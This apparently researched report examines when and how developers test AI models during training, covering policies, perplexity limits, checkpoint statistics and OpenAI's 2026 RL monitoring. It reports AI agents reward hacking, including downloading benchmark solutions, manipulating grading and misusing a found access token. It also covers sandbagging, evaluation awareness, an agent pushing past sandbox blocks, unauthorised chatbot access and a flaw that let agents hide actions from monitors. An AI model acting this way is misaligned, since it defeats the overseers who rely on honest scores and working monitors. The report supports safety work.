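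The assessment process is also narrow in scope. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight. A model that is still in training and not yet used within the company appears to fall outside it. Separately, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

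The only fixed interval for a model's risk assessment is OpenAI's six-month schedule for deciding whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month.

OpenAI may well test unfinished models more often than these documents require. But outsiders judging whether its monitoring is adequate can't assume it does, because skipping a test halfway through a run would not break any commitment in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

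Anthropic kept its testing intervals for longer. Its tests also had consequences beyond release. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could "deploy or store" a model if either the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards and tested the model again.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic no longer makes that commitment unilaterally, because it believes the world may become less safe if one developer stops while less careful ones continue. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks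 this is appropriate.

The risk assessment sections of version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, contain no compute interval. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and an explanation of why it considers the risks acceptable. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either through automated research or through their own harmful behaviour. Reports must also cover any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

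Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis between reports if it determines that the risks of a model it has deployed internally significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days from that determination to publish, so the deadline doesn't set when anyone first tests the model. These publication rules don't require a test during pre-training, before Anthropic has deployed the new model even internally.

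Another of Anthropic's plans covers training directly. Once AI can automate much of AI research, the company plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems, such as training processes or data that conflict with the published principles for its models. The logs might reveal that a run was teaching the wrong behaviour, but they would not show how capable a checkpoint had become.

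In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its numerical testing intervals with an intention to test its most powerful models regularly. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. METR found that nine cover how often to test and eight set conditions for halting development.

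Only seven policies cover both how often to test and the conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and Naver cover only the frequency of tests, NVIDIA covers only the conditions for halting, and xAI and Cohere cover neither. Meta says unusually directly that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and it cannot mitigate the risk. METR's count reflects policies as of December 2025 and includes Anthropic's policy from before the rewrite. It also includes vague provisions, so a policy can count as covering the frequency of tests without committing the company to any particular test during training.

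### What the law adds

The European Union comes closest to requiring tests during training. Developers can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's section on safety covers models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Signatories to the Code agree to carry out lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points over a model's whole life. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses when answering, or what tools it can use. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standard. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points but must describe and justify them in its framework.

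A compute interval like those of 2023 would fit this description, and so would a test at the end of each training stage. OpenAI's public examples are instead an updated release and a suspected change in risk. OpenAI describes its document as the public summary of a fuller framework under the Code, so the full version may be more specific.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about timing and does not require a test at any particular point in training. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to METR's extract, these larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they review their assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.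 They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, by default every three months.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that writes that it will test at every fourfold increase in compute therefore takes on a legal duty, which it could almost entirely avoid by writing that it may test during development. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments, although it does not prove that OpenAI chose its wording for that reason.

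New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. The companies have since dropped their own intervals for testing during a training run, and neither state's law sets any.

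In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter law that would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or deploy it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases. An assessment before training has to rely on forecasts and earlier models, so it could not replace tests of the checkpoints.

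### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it did not train on. Log-perplexity is the same average prediction error as the loss, calculated on this held-out text:

perplexity = e^L, where L is the average loss per token

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of one half for the correct next token. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published scores for several of the company's models and described what each could do. The probabilities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

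| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capabilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

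He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. They argue that developers should pass the first threshold only if they can still monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects the limits to change as safeguards improve.

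Perplexity is a more practical trigger during pre-training than effective compute. A team can measure it at any checkpoint by running the model on a fixed set of text. A better algorithm lowers the held-out loss directly, so the team doesn't have to estimate the efficiency gain first. With effective compute, a tenfold efficiency gain would move the fourfold test in the earlier example from 50 per cent of the run to 5 per cent, and a developer that had not yet measured the gain would miss the test. This advantage could matter more if AI speeds up research on training methods. Pachocki thinks a sudden series of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

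The main weakness is that perplexity largely misses progress made after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although almost three years separated them. A perplexity limit alone would therefore have registered little change between the two. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

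Scores from different developers are also hard to compare because the loss depends on the text as well as the model, as with the K2-Horizon flagship's two data mixtures. OpenAI calculates its scores on its internal code, which is reasonable for tracking its own progress but narrow for an industry standard.

The way a model divides text into tokens matters too. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well. If the first model's tokens average four bytes and its loss is 0.8 per token, a second model whose tokens average three bytes will have a loss of 0.6. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's mathematics model, yet it reflects no difference in ability. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested using bits per byte to correct for this:

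bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Both models in the example score 0.29. The correction removes the effect of token length, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use for the test. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Suleyman said this was close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

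It is also unclear where to set a limit. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. The loss cannot fall to zero because some of the uncertainty in a text is irreducible, but the lowest achievable value is unknown. He expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller drops in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, limits set at equal intervals of perplexity would allow increasingly large capability gains between checks.

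PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for one. OpenAI has also not said who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they come from the company's internal code. An enforceable limit would need an evaluation set that an independent tester can run but developers cannot train on.

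## Testing an intermediate checkpoint for capabilities and behaviour

A test schedule or a perplexity limit determines only when to test. The checkpoint due for testing may be unable to follow an instruction, and its score may differ by several points from the next checkpoint's. A developer therefore has to do some work on the checkpoint, or on several neighbouring ones, before a low score is good evidence that the model lacks an ability.

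### Why unfinished models score badly

A model fresh from pre-training, called a base model, only continues text. Given an exam question, it may write more exam questions instead of an answer. Testers usually avoid this by putting worked examples in the prompt, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. Neither method works well for long tasks that require the model to use tools and respond to their output.

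The testing method can change the score considerably. *No Second Run* (2026) recommends testing a base model under several prompt formats and keeping its best result, so that the score depends less on how well the model handles any one format. Because the scores are noisy, this overstates ability slightly, but overstating is safer than understating when a test is meant to rule out a dangerous skill. The format also has to stay fixed over time. The K2 Team changed its evaluation protocol between pre-training and mid-training, and *K2-Horizon* warns against reading the resulting jumps in its score curves as gains.

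A high learning rate also hides ability. Large updates keep the weights moving around a good solution without settling into it, and scores rise once the learning rate comes down. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints, which had not finished their learning-rate schedule, consistently did worse on general benchmarks and mathematics. A checkpoint's raw score therefore underestimates the ability that a developer, or someone who had stolen the weights, could get by finishing the training from there.

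Scores also jump between adjacent checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked at the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models, when little about the models should have been changing. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores ranged over 1.7 percentage points. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's last few scores divided by their average. This noise closely tracked the variation from retraining the model with different starting weights or a different order of data, so a developer can estimate that variation from a single run.

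Differences of that size can reverse a conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared ordinary training with a recipe that begins on synthetic data. In one comparison at step 10,000, the synthetic recipe was ahead by 2.93 points. Averaged over six checkpoints, it was behind by 0.28 points and led at only two.

### How much a small test can resolve

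Part of the jumpiness comes from the test itself. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A checkpoint that scores 50 per cent on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 43 to 57 per cent. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, is about this size. A standard error of one point would require 2,500 questions.

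Giving two checkpoints the same questions helps, because the difficulty of the questions then largely cancels out. What matters is how many answers changed:

SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is the number of questions that only the later checkpoint got right, and c is the number that only the earlier one got right. If b is 20 and c is 10 on a 200-question test, the score has risen by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The standard error would have been 5 if each checkpoint had answered a separate set of 200 questions. Even when both answer the same questions, the rise is less than two standard errors and could be chance.

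Small tests do more harm when a developer uses them to choose among checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an RL project that picked its best checkpoints using 36 questions, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±16 points. When the developers retested with 500 questions, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The highest of many noisy scores usually reflects luck as well as quality. The version of the method that had looked best was still best, but by a smaller margin.

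The K2 Team averaged scores over 16 attempts per question on GPQA Diamond and 32 on a mathematics competition, which removes much of the randomness in individual answers but does not widen the range of questions. Its Terminal-Bench results come from eight attempts at each of 89 tasks. The standard error of the final 70.2 per cent pass rate would be 1.7 percentage points if all 712 attempts were independent, and 4.8 points if the eight attempts at a task always had the same result. The right figure for predicting performance on similar tasks lies somewhere between the two.

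Developers can also drop the tests that fluctuate most. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, measured the noise of each benchmark across checkpoints and switched from 1,000-question subsets to full test sets where possible. It removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring yes and favouring no. Heineman and colleagues found that a well-chosen subset with fewer than half the questions can be more informative than the whole set, and that measuring perplexity instead of accuracy often reduces noise. Safety teams should be careful about dropping questions, because one that almost every model fails adds little to a ranking today but may later reveal a rare and dangerous skill.

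### Averaging nearby checkpoints

The cheapest way to steady a result is to use several checkpoints. A team can average their scores, which Heineman and colleagues found improves predictions of how larger models will perform. It can also average the weights and test the single merged model. With four equally weighted checkpoints, the merged weights are:

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄)/4 = θ₁ + ¾(θ₂ − θ₁) + ½(θ₃ − θ₂) + ¼(θ₄ − θ₃)

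The second form shows why this works. The merged model keeps three quarters of the earliest change, half of the next and a quarter of the latest, much as if the learning rate had been falling. *WSM* (2025) develops merging as a replacement for learning-rate decay, and the K2 Team relied on the same effect when it averaged checkpoints before mid-training. Merging only approximates decay, because the training software computed every update at the high learning rate, and a real decay would have led to different weights along the way.

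*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes NVIDIA's test of the method on a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 25 billion. While the learning rate was constant, the best merged model averaged 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. At each point, the team tried windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and reported the best result, so a little of the gain may come from choosing the window after seeing the scores.

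Merging also makes progress look steadier. *MaP* (2025) measured how closely the order of the scores matched the order of the checkpoints, and found that merging as few as four to eight checkpoints, 12.5 billion tokens apart, substantially improved this match on most benchmarks. However, merging would also smooth over a real drop in performance.

The method depends on closely spaced checkpoints. *WSM* found that wider windows and finer spacing both tended to help, though they require more storage. On the K2-Horizon flagship's schedule, eight consecutive checkpoints span about 59 billion tokens, and their weights alone would take about 6 terabytes at 16 bits per number. The milestone checkpoints are too far apart to merge this way, so a team would have to build the merged model before its software deletes the more frequent checkpoints.

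*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tests an alternative to mixing weights, which is to take a majority vote among several adjacent checkpoints on each question. Voting avoids any damage from mixing, but the developer has to run every checkpoint in the group, and the method is hard to apply to a long task with no fixed list of answers.

Averaging checkpoints is least reliable for detecting an ability that has only just appeared. If only the last of four checkpoints has the ability, the merged model includes just a quarter of the weight change between the third and fourth checkpoints and may fail the test. A safety team should test the latest checkpoint as well as the merged one. This is essential in an RL run, because the latest checkpoint is the model operating the tools.

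### Finishing a copy of the model

A more direct remedy is to branch the run. The developer copies a checkpoint, trains the copy on a limited number of tokens while lowering its learning rate to near zero, and tests the result. The main run continues from the original weights.

This gives a better estimate of what the model could do if training stopped there, but it takes far more compute than merging. *Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that its schedule would have needed about four such branches, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion. These would have used 4 trillion tokens in total, or 16 per cent of the pre-training budget.

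Merging checkpoints can replace a short decay branch more easily than a long one. In the Nemotron run, the gap between merged and ordinary checkpoints closed as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens. On a smaller model, NVIDIA found that merging beat an actual learning-rate decay of about 500 billion tokens, but found no advantage over decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion.

The developer must also choose the branch's training data. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality text after 80 per cent of the training tokens, just as the learning rate began to fall, so both changes contributed to the model's final scores. Keeping the current data mixture in the branch isolates the effect of the learning rate, while using the final mixture gives a better forecast of the finished base model. Either way, the result is a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

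### A light round of post-training

Developers fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint on the same small set of demonstrations and then test it. This can change how the checkpoints rank. In *No Second Run*, the average base-model score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 between two checkpoints, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Both changes are small enough to be partly noise, but they show how someone looking only at base scores could conclude that a run had stalled when the model was still becoming easier to improve through fine-tuning.

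*ZGCM-1* (2026) applied this kind of probe throughout the mid-training of an open model built for mathematics and web search. From the end of general pre-training to the end of mid-training, the fine-tuned copies improved from 35.83 to 74.12 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 29.57 to 72.64 per cent on a test of following instructions. All the copies trained on the same demonstrations, so most of the difference should come from the checkpoints. But the last copy trained on them three times and the others twice, which makes the last part of the rise harder to interpret.

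The amount of fine-tuning matters too. *No Second Run* fits a learning curve to each base model, using its scores after different amounts of fine-tuning. In general terms:

S(n) = a + b ln n

In the curve S = a + b ln n, S is the score, n is the amount of fine-tuning data in thousands of examples, a is the starting level, and b is how quickly the model learns. If one checkpoint follows 50 + 2 ln n and another follows 44 + 4 ln n, the second overtakes the first at n = e³, or about 20,000 examples. A probe with 5,000 examples would therefore give the wrong ranking for fine-tuning beyond that point. Fitting the curve takes several tests per checkpoint, but it shows whether more fine-tuning would still bring large gains.

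*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) introduces ASAP, a method for testing whether a base checkpoint can act as an agent before any fine-tuning. ASAP distinguished checkpoints from different pre-training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model and identified which behaviours had improved. When the researchers gave several base models the same light fine-tuning, their ranking stayed the same. This supports using such a test to choose which checkpoints to develop further, although the scores themselves may not match those of a finished agent.

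Light post-training brings out only the capabilities its demonstrations cover. If they contain no laboratory planning or network intrusion, the model may still perform poorly at both. The demonstrations may also teach it to refuse questions a safety team needs to ask. A few thousand demonstrations can't replace a full RL stage, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

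The strongest form of elicitation trains the model for the task of concern. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the frontier, says that to show a model cannot do a task, testers should make the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the weights and code could make. This may include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks, building the best software around it, connecting it to useful tools and running several copies together.

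For testing, developers also keep versions of their models with weaker safety training, known as low-refusal or helpful-only models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, recommends these in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) because standard safety training hides abilities that even actors with few resources could recover. When a model refuses a request, testers learn how it behaves but not whether it has the knowledge to comply.

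Fine-tuning can reveal an ability a checkpoint already has or teach it a new one, and the two are hard to tell apart. A checkpoint that succeeds after a few dozen examples probably had most of the skill already, while one that needs tens of thousands may have learned much of it during the test. Success after that much training still matters if attackers could do the same training, but it is weaker evidence of what the checkpoint would do without it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the checkpoint might have succeeded with better data or tools.

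This kind of test also produces a model more dangerous than the one in training. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning access could reveal security-critical information and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model. They think developers can manage these risks by letting outside evaluators use such models through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights.

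### From cheap proxies to trials with experts

No developer can give every checkpoint every treatment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes several levels of testing, from automated measurements to trials with human participants.

| Level of test | What it establishes | Time or effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading indicators during training | Whether perplexity or benchmark scores depart from the pattern of earlier models | Automated and potentially continuous | Developers can't reliably translate a score change into real-world ability |
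| Relative assessment | Whether the model is more capable than one already judged safe | Days | Benchmarks relate only indirectly to harm |
| Bottleneck assessment | Whether the model removes a known obstacle to serious harm, such as lack of laboratory skill | A few days to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer | Experts may have chosen the wrong obstacle |
| Threat simulation | How far the model helps people or software through a large part of an attack scenario | Extremely resource-intensive | Safe stand-ins replace the real task, and samples may be small |

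The less demanding levels of testing help a team decide when to use the more demanding ones. During training, a team can track perplexity on scientific text and scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. Some developers have begun building dashboards that show these indicators in real time, though the Forum said in 2025 that this was not yet established practice. An unusual jump in a relevant area calls for more thorough testing. An unexpectedly low score may also call for it, because the evaluation may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

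METR's template makes this a rule. A developer sets score limits on general benchmarks and on quick tests of biology, cyber attack and AI research, and begins fuller evaluations if the model reaches any of them. The limits should be well below expert performance to leave a margin for error in the quick tests. For one test of laboratory protocols, for example, the template lists an average expert score of 38.4 per cent and a score of 33 per cent for OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Developers would now have to choose harder tests, since a benchmark on which every new model scores near the maximum can't show a jump in capability.

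Bottleneck assessments need a model whose capabilities have been properly elicited, so a raw base checkpoint is poorly suited to them. If the bottleneck is that novices can't troubleshoot a failed experiment, for example, testers would give a low-refusal, fine-tuned model troubleshooting problems and compare its answers with those of experts. If its answers are much worse, the bottleneck probably remains. If the model succeeds on the tests for every bottleneck the developer has identified, the next step may be a threat simulation or immediate safeguards.

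In a threat simulation for biology, one group of novices could attempt a safe imitation of a key procedure with the model's help, while a second group attempts it without. With 50 people in each group and success rates of 20 per cent with the model and 10 per cent without, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the apparent doubling could still be due to chance. The Forum thinks these studies may not be feasible or informative for every model and may be better used periodically.

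The order of testing also depends on the threat. People with few resources can usually misuse a model only after its release, so some biological tests can wait until late in development. Autonomous or deceptive behaviour can cause harm before release, and a capable attacker could steal the weights before training ends, so tests for these threats have the highest priority at intermediate checkpoints.

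### What developers have disclosed about their checkpoints

Most evidence in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, concerns versions at or near release. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 was an early exception. The company ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on several checkpoints from different points in training, including helpful-only versions, and reported the highest scores across them. Reporting the maximum makes sense because missing a danger is worse than overestimating one, though the highest of several noisy scores is probably somewhat too high.

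According to the same card, tests showed that early versions of Claude Opus 4 too readily followed harmful instructions from whoever set up the system, and Anthropic responded with further changes to training that largely corrected the problem. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined one early version and advised against deploying it. Those findings came from tests of behaviour, and a team that measured only capabilities could have missed them.

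A test result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring whether they can evaluate a nearby checkpoint in depth and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable limits. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. Developers therefore allow for further change when they apply an earlier result to the final model, and try to test a version identical or very close to the one they release.

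Outside evaluators usually get access to a model at the end of development and have little time to test it. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough time to run prepared tests, but it leaves little for fine-tuning the model, building better tools around it or investigating a strange result. Access to earlier checkpoints would give outside evaluators more time, but they would also need to check what changed afterwards.

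### Behaviour across the K2-Horizon stages

Most of the flagship's improvement on Terminal-Bench came during fine-tuning, after RL had ended. *K2-Horizon* examines the reasons in unusual detail, and they show how stage-by-stage scores can mislead. The test software rejects responses that aren't in the format it requires. Rejections rose from 1.49 to 3.26 per attempt during RL, then fell to 0.11 by the end of fine-tuning.

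Some of that late gain was therefore elicitation. The model had never seen the test's terminal software during mid-training or RL, but the fine-tuning data included demonstrations of it. Those demonstrations also explain why the model learned to wait when the terminal stalled. The agent in them waited in 70.1 per cent of the turns that followed unchanged output, compared with none of 446 such turns in the terminal data from late mid-training. A short fine-tuning probe in the right format after RL might have revealed part of the improvement earlier. It is unclear how much, because the full fine-tuning stage was much longer than a probe and also taught the model other things.

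The model's way of working also changed between mid-training and release. Its average attempt shortened from 43.6 turns to 24.9, and the share of turns it spent checking its work fell from 17.4 to 11.7 per cent. A larger share of its file operations were reads. Two stronger closed models checked at similar rates and passed more often, so the drop in checking doesn't necessarily mean the model became careless.

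A pass doesn't prove that the agent solved the task. The K2 Team audited the released model's 500 successful attempts for reward hacking, or exploiting the test to get a good score. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full record of each attempt together with the task, the reference solution and the scoring program's output. It flagged 24 of the 500 attempts, all from 10 of the 89 tasks. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 per cent.

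In eight of the flagged attempts, the agent had read the expected answer in a setup script. In five, it copied a fix from a public code repository, and in five others it used correct results that the task's own files exposed. It downloaded the benchmark's solution in four cases and manipulated the grading in two. The team audited only the released model's successful attempts, so the audit can't show when during training the behaviour began or how often the agent tried to cheat and failed. Running the same check on the successful attempts of each earlier stage would show when the behaviour began, and the team may already have the records to do this.

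*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* found little sign that base models used network access to cheat on its tests. Together with the result in *K2-Horizon*, this is a reason to repeat the audit after every post-training stage. The two results don't establish that post-training causes reward hacking, because the models and tasks differed.

### When the model recognises a test

A further problem is that recognising the test can raise the score, as happened in one of the flagged attempts. The agent had accidentally destroyed the file it was supposed to recover. It then reasoned that the task might come from a public benchmark, searched for it using an access token it had found, and downloaded material from the official solution.

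Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and it can distort results in either direction. A model may search for the answers (as in this case), behave better than it would in real use, or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills.

For anyone comparing checkpoints, the difficulty is that awareness can itself grow during training. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that its rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over an experimental RL run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of attempts when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. The measured rate would be:

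observed rate = r(1 − q)

r is the rate of misbehaviour when the model is unaware, and q is the share of attempts in which it recognises the test. If q rises from 2 to 20.6 per cent, the observed rate falls from 9.8 to 7.9 per cent. The model would seem to have improved by about a fifth although its behaviour outside tests had not changed. Real models are less tidy than this, since recognising a test doesn't always alter what they do.

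Reading the model's written reasoning is the most accessible check. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators access to it because it can help them distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Testers can report results separately for attempts with and without signs of awareness, and repeat part of the test in settings that look more like ordinary use. If the improvement appears only when the model mentions a test, the later checkpoint is probably no safer.

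## Live monitoring of reinforcement-learning runs and the pauses of 2026

During an RL run, a model executes code and calls tools while its weights are still changing, so it can cause harm before the developer has saved the next checkpoint, let alone tested it. A model in pre-training only predicts text, so it can't do anything in the world between checkpoints.

Developers therefore have to watch what the model does during the run. OpenAI greatly expanded this monitoring in 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. It also paused RL training twice, and Anthropic postponed a pre-training run.

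### Why checkpoint tests aren't enough

A checkpoint test shows how the model behaves in an environment the testers prepared. But the training environment may contain a weakness nobody knows about, such as the access token that let the K2 Team's agents into the team's private repositories. To learn whether an agent has used such a weakness, the team has to examine what the agents did during training.

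RL can also reinforce an unauthorised action before anyone tests for it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Seven fail and score 0, and one scores 1 because the agent took the answer from a system it should not have entered. The advantage of the successful attempt is:

A = (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65

The other attempts each get about −0.38. The update therefore makes everything the agent did in the successful attempt more likely, including the break-in. Pausing the run prevents further attempts but doesn't undo the updates. To remove their effect, the team would have to roll back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour first earned a reward.

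Longer tasks give a model more chances to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way round. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and the company found it during limited internal use. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

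OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity, so it restored limited access. The replay is modest evidence that the safeguards work, because the model doesn't act the same way each time. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so a new kind of failure might still get through.

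### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI was already monitoring its frontier RL runs and internal deployments, but not every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider system with several layers.

The first layer consists of activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to a series of automated investigators, which use more computation at each level. The investigators check the model's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

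This arrangement limits the compute needed for monitoring, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors. It also keeps the number of alerts manageable. If a developer's agents generated a billion tokens a day and the classifiers wrongly flagged one token in a million, there would be 1,000 false flags a day, far too many for staff to examine by hand.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

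The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on continuing, since a team that is still unsure after half an hour has to stop. But the two periods together can last an hour, and they start only once the system detects something. The model would not train much further in an hour, which is less than 1 per cent of the 4.7 days that the K2-Horizon experts spent in RL, but that is a long time to leave an agent running if it has already reached an outside system.

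The requirement covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. It then extended the requirement to all Astra inference that involved tools.

Activation classifiers and developmental signals both depend on a model's internals, but a classifier flags activity that looks wrong now, while a developmental signal would flag a change in the model between checkpoints, whether or not the model had done anything wrong. A classifier fitted to one checkpoint may work less well on a later one, because training changes the internal activity it relies on. Operators would therefore need to recheck the classifiers during the run. OpenAI's August post gives no error rates for the classifiers.

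### The alert of 20 September

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model in training consulted an external chatbot, which its task did not permit. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI found that an expected automatic stop had not happened, which caused confusion during the response.

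The alert came well within the August target, so most of the delay was in the response. If OpenAI classed the event as a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff should have paused the run within about half an hour of the alert unless they could show it was false. To judge a monitoring system, a developer needs to know its detection rate and also run drills that measure the time from the first flag until the run has stopped.

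Detection has weaknesses too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A loss monitor is less vulnerable to this problem, because a model that is only predicting text has no tools to interfere with the log.

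### Written evidence before a run continues

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published eight days after the incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

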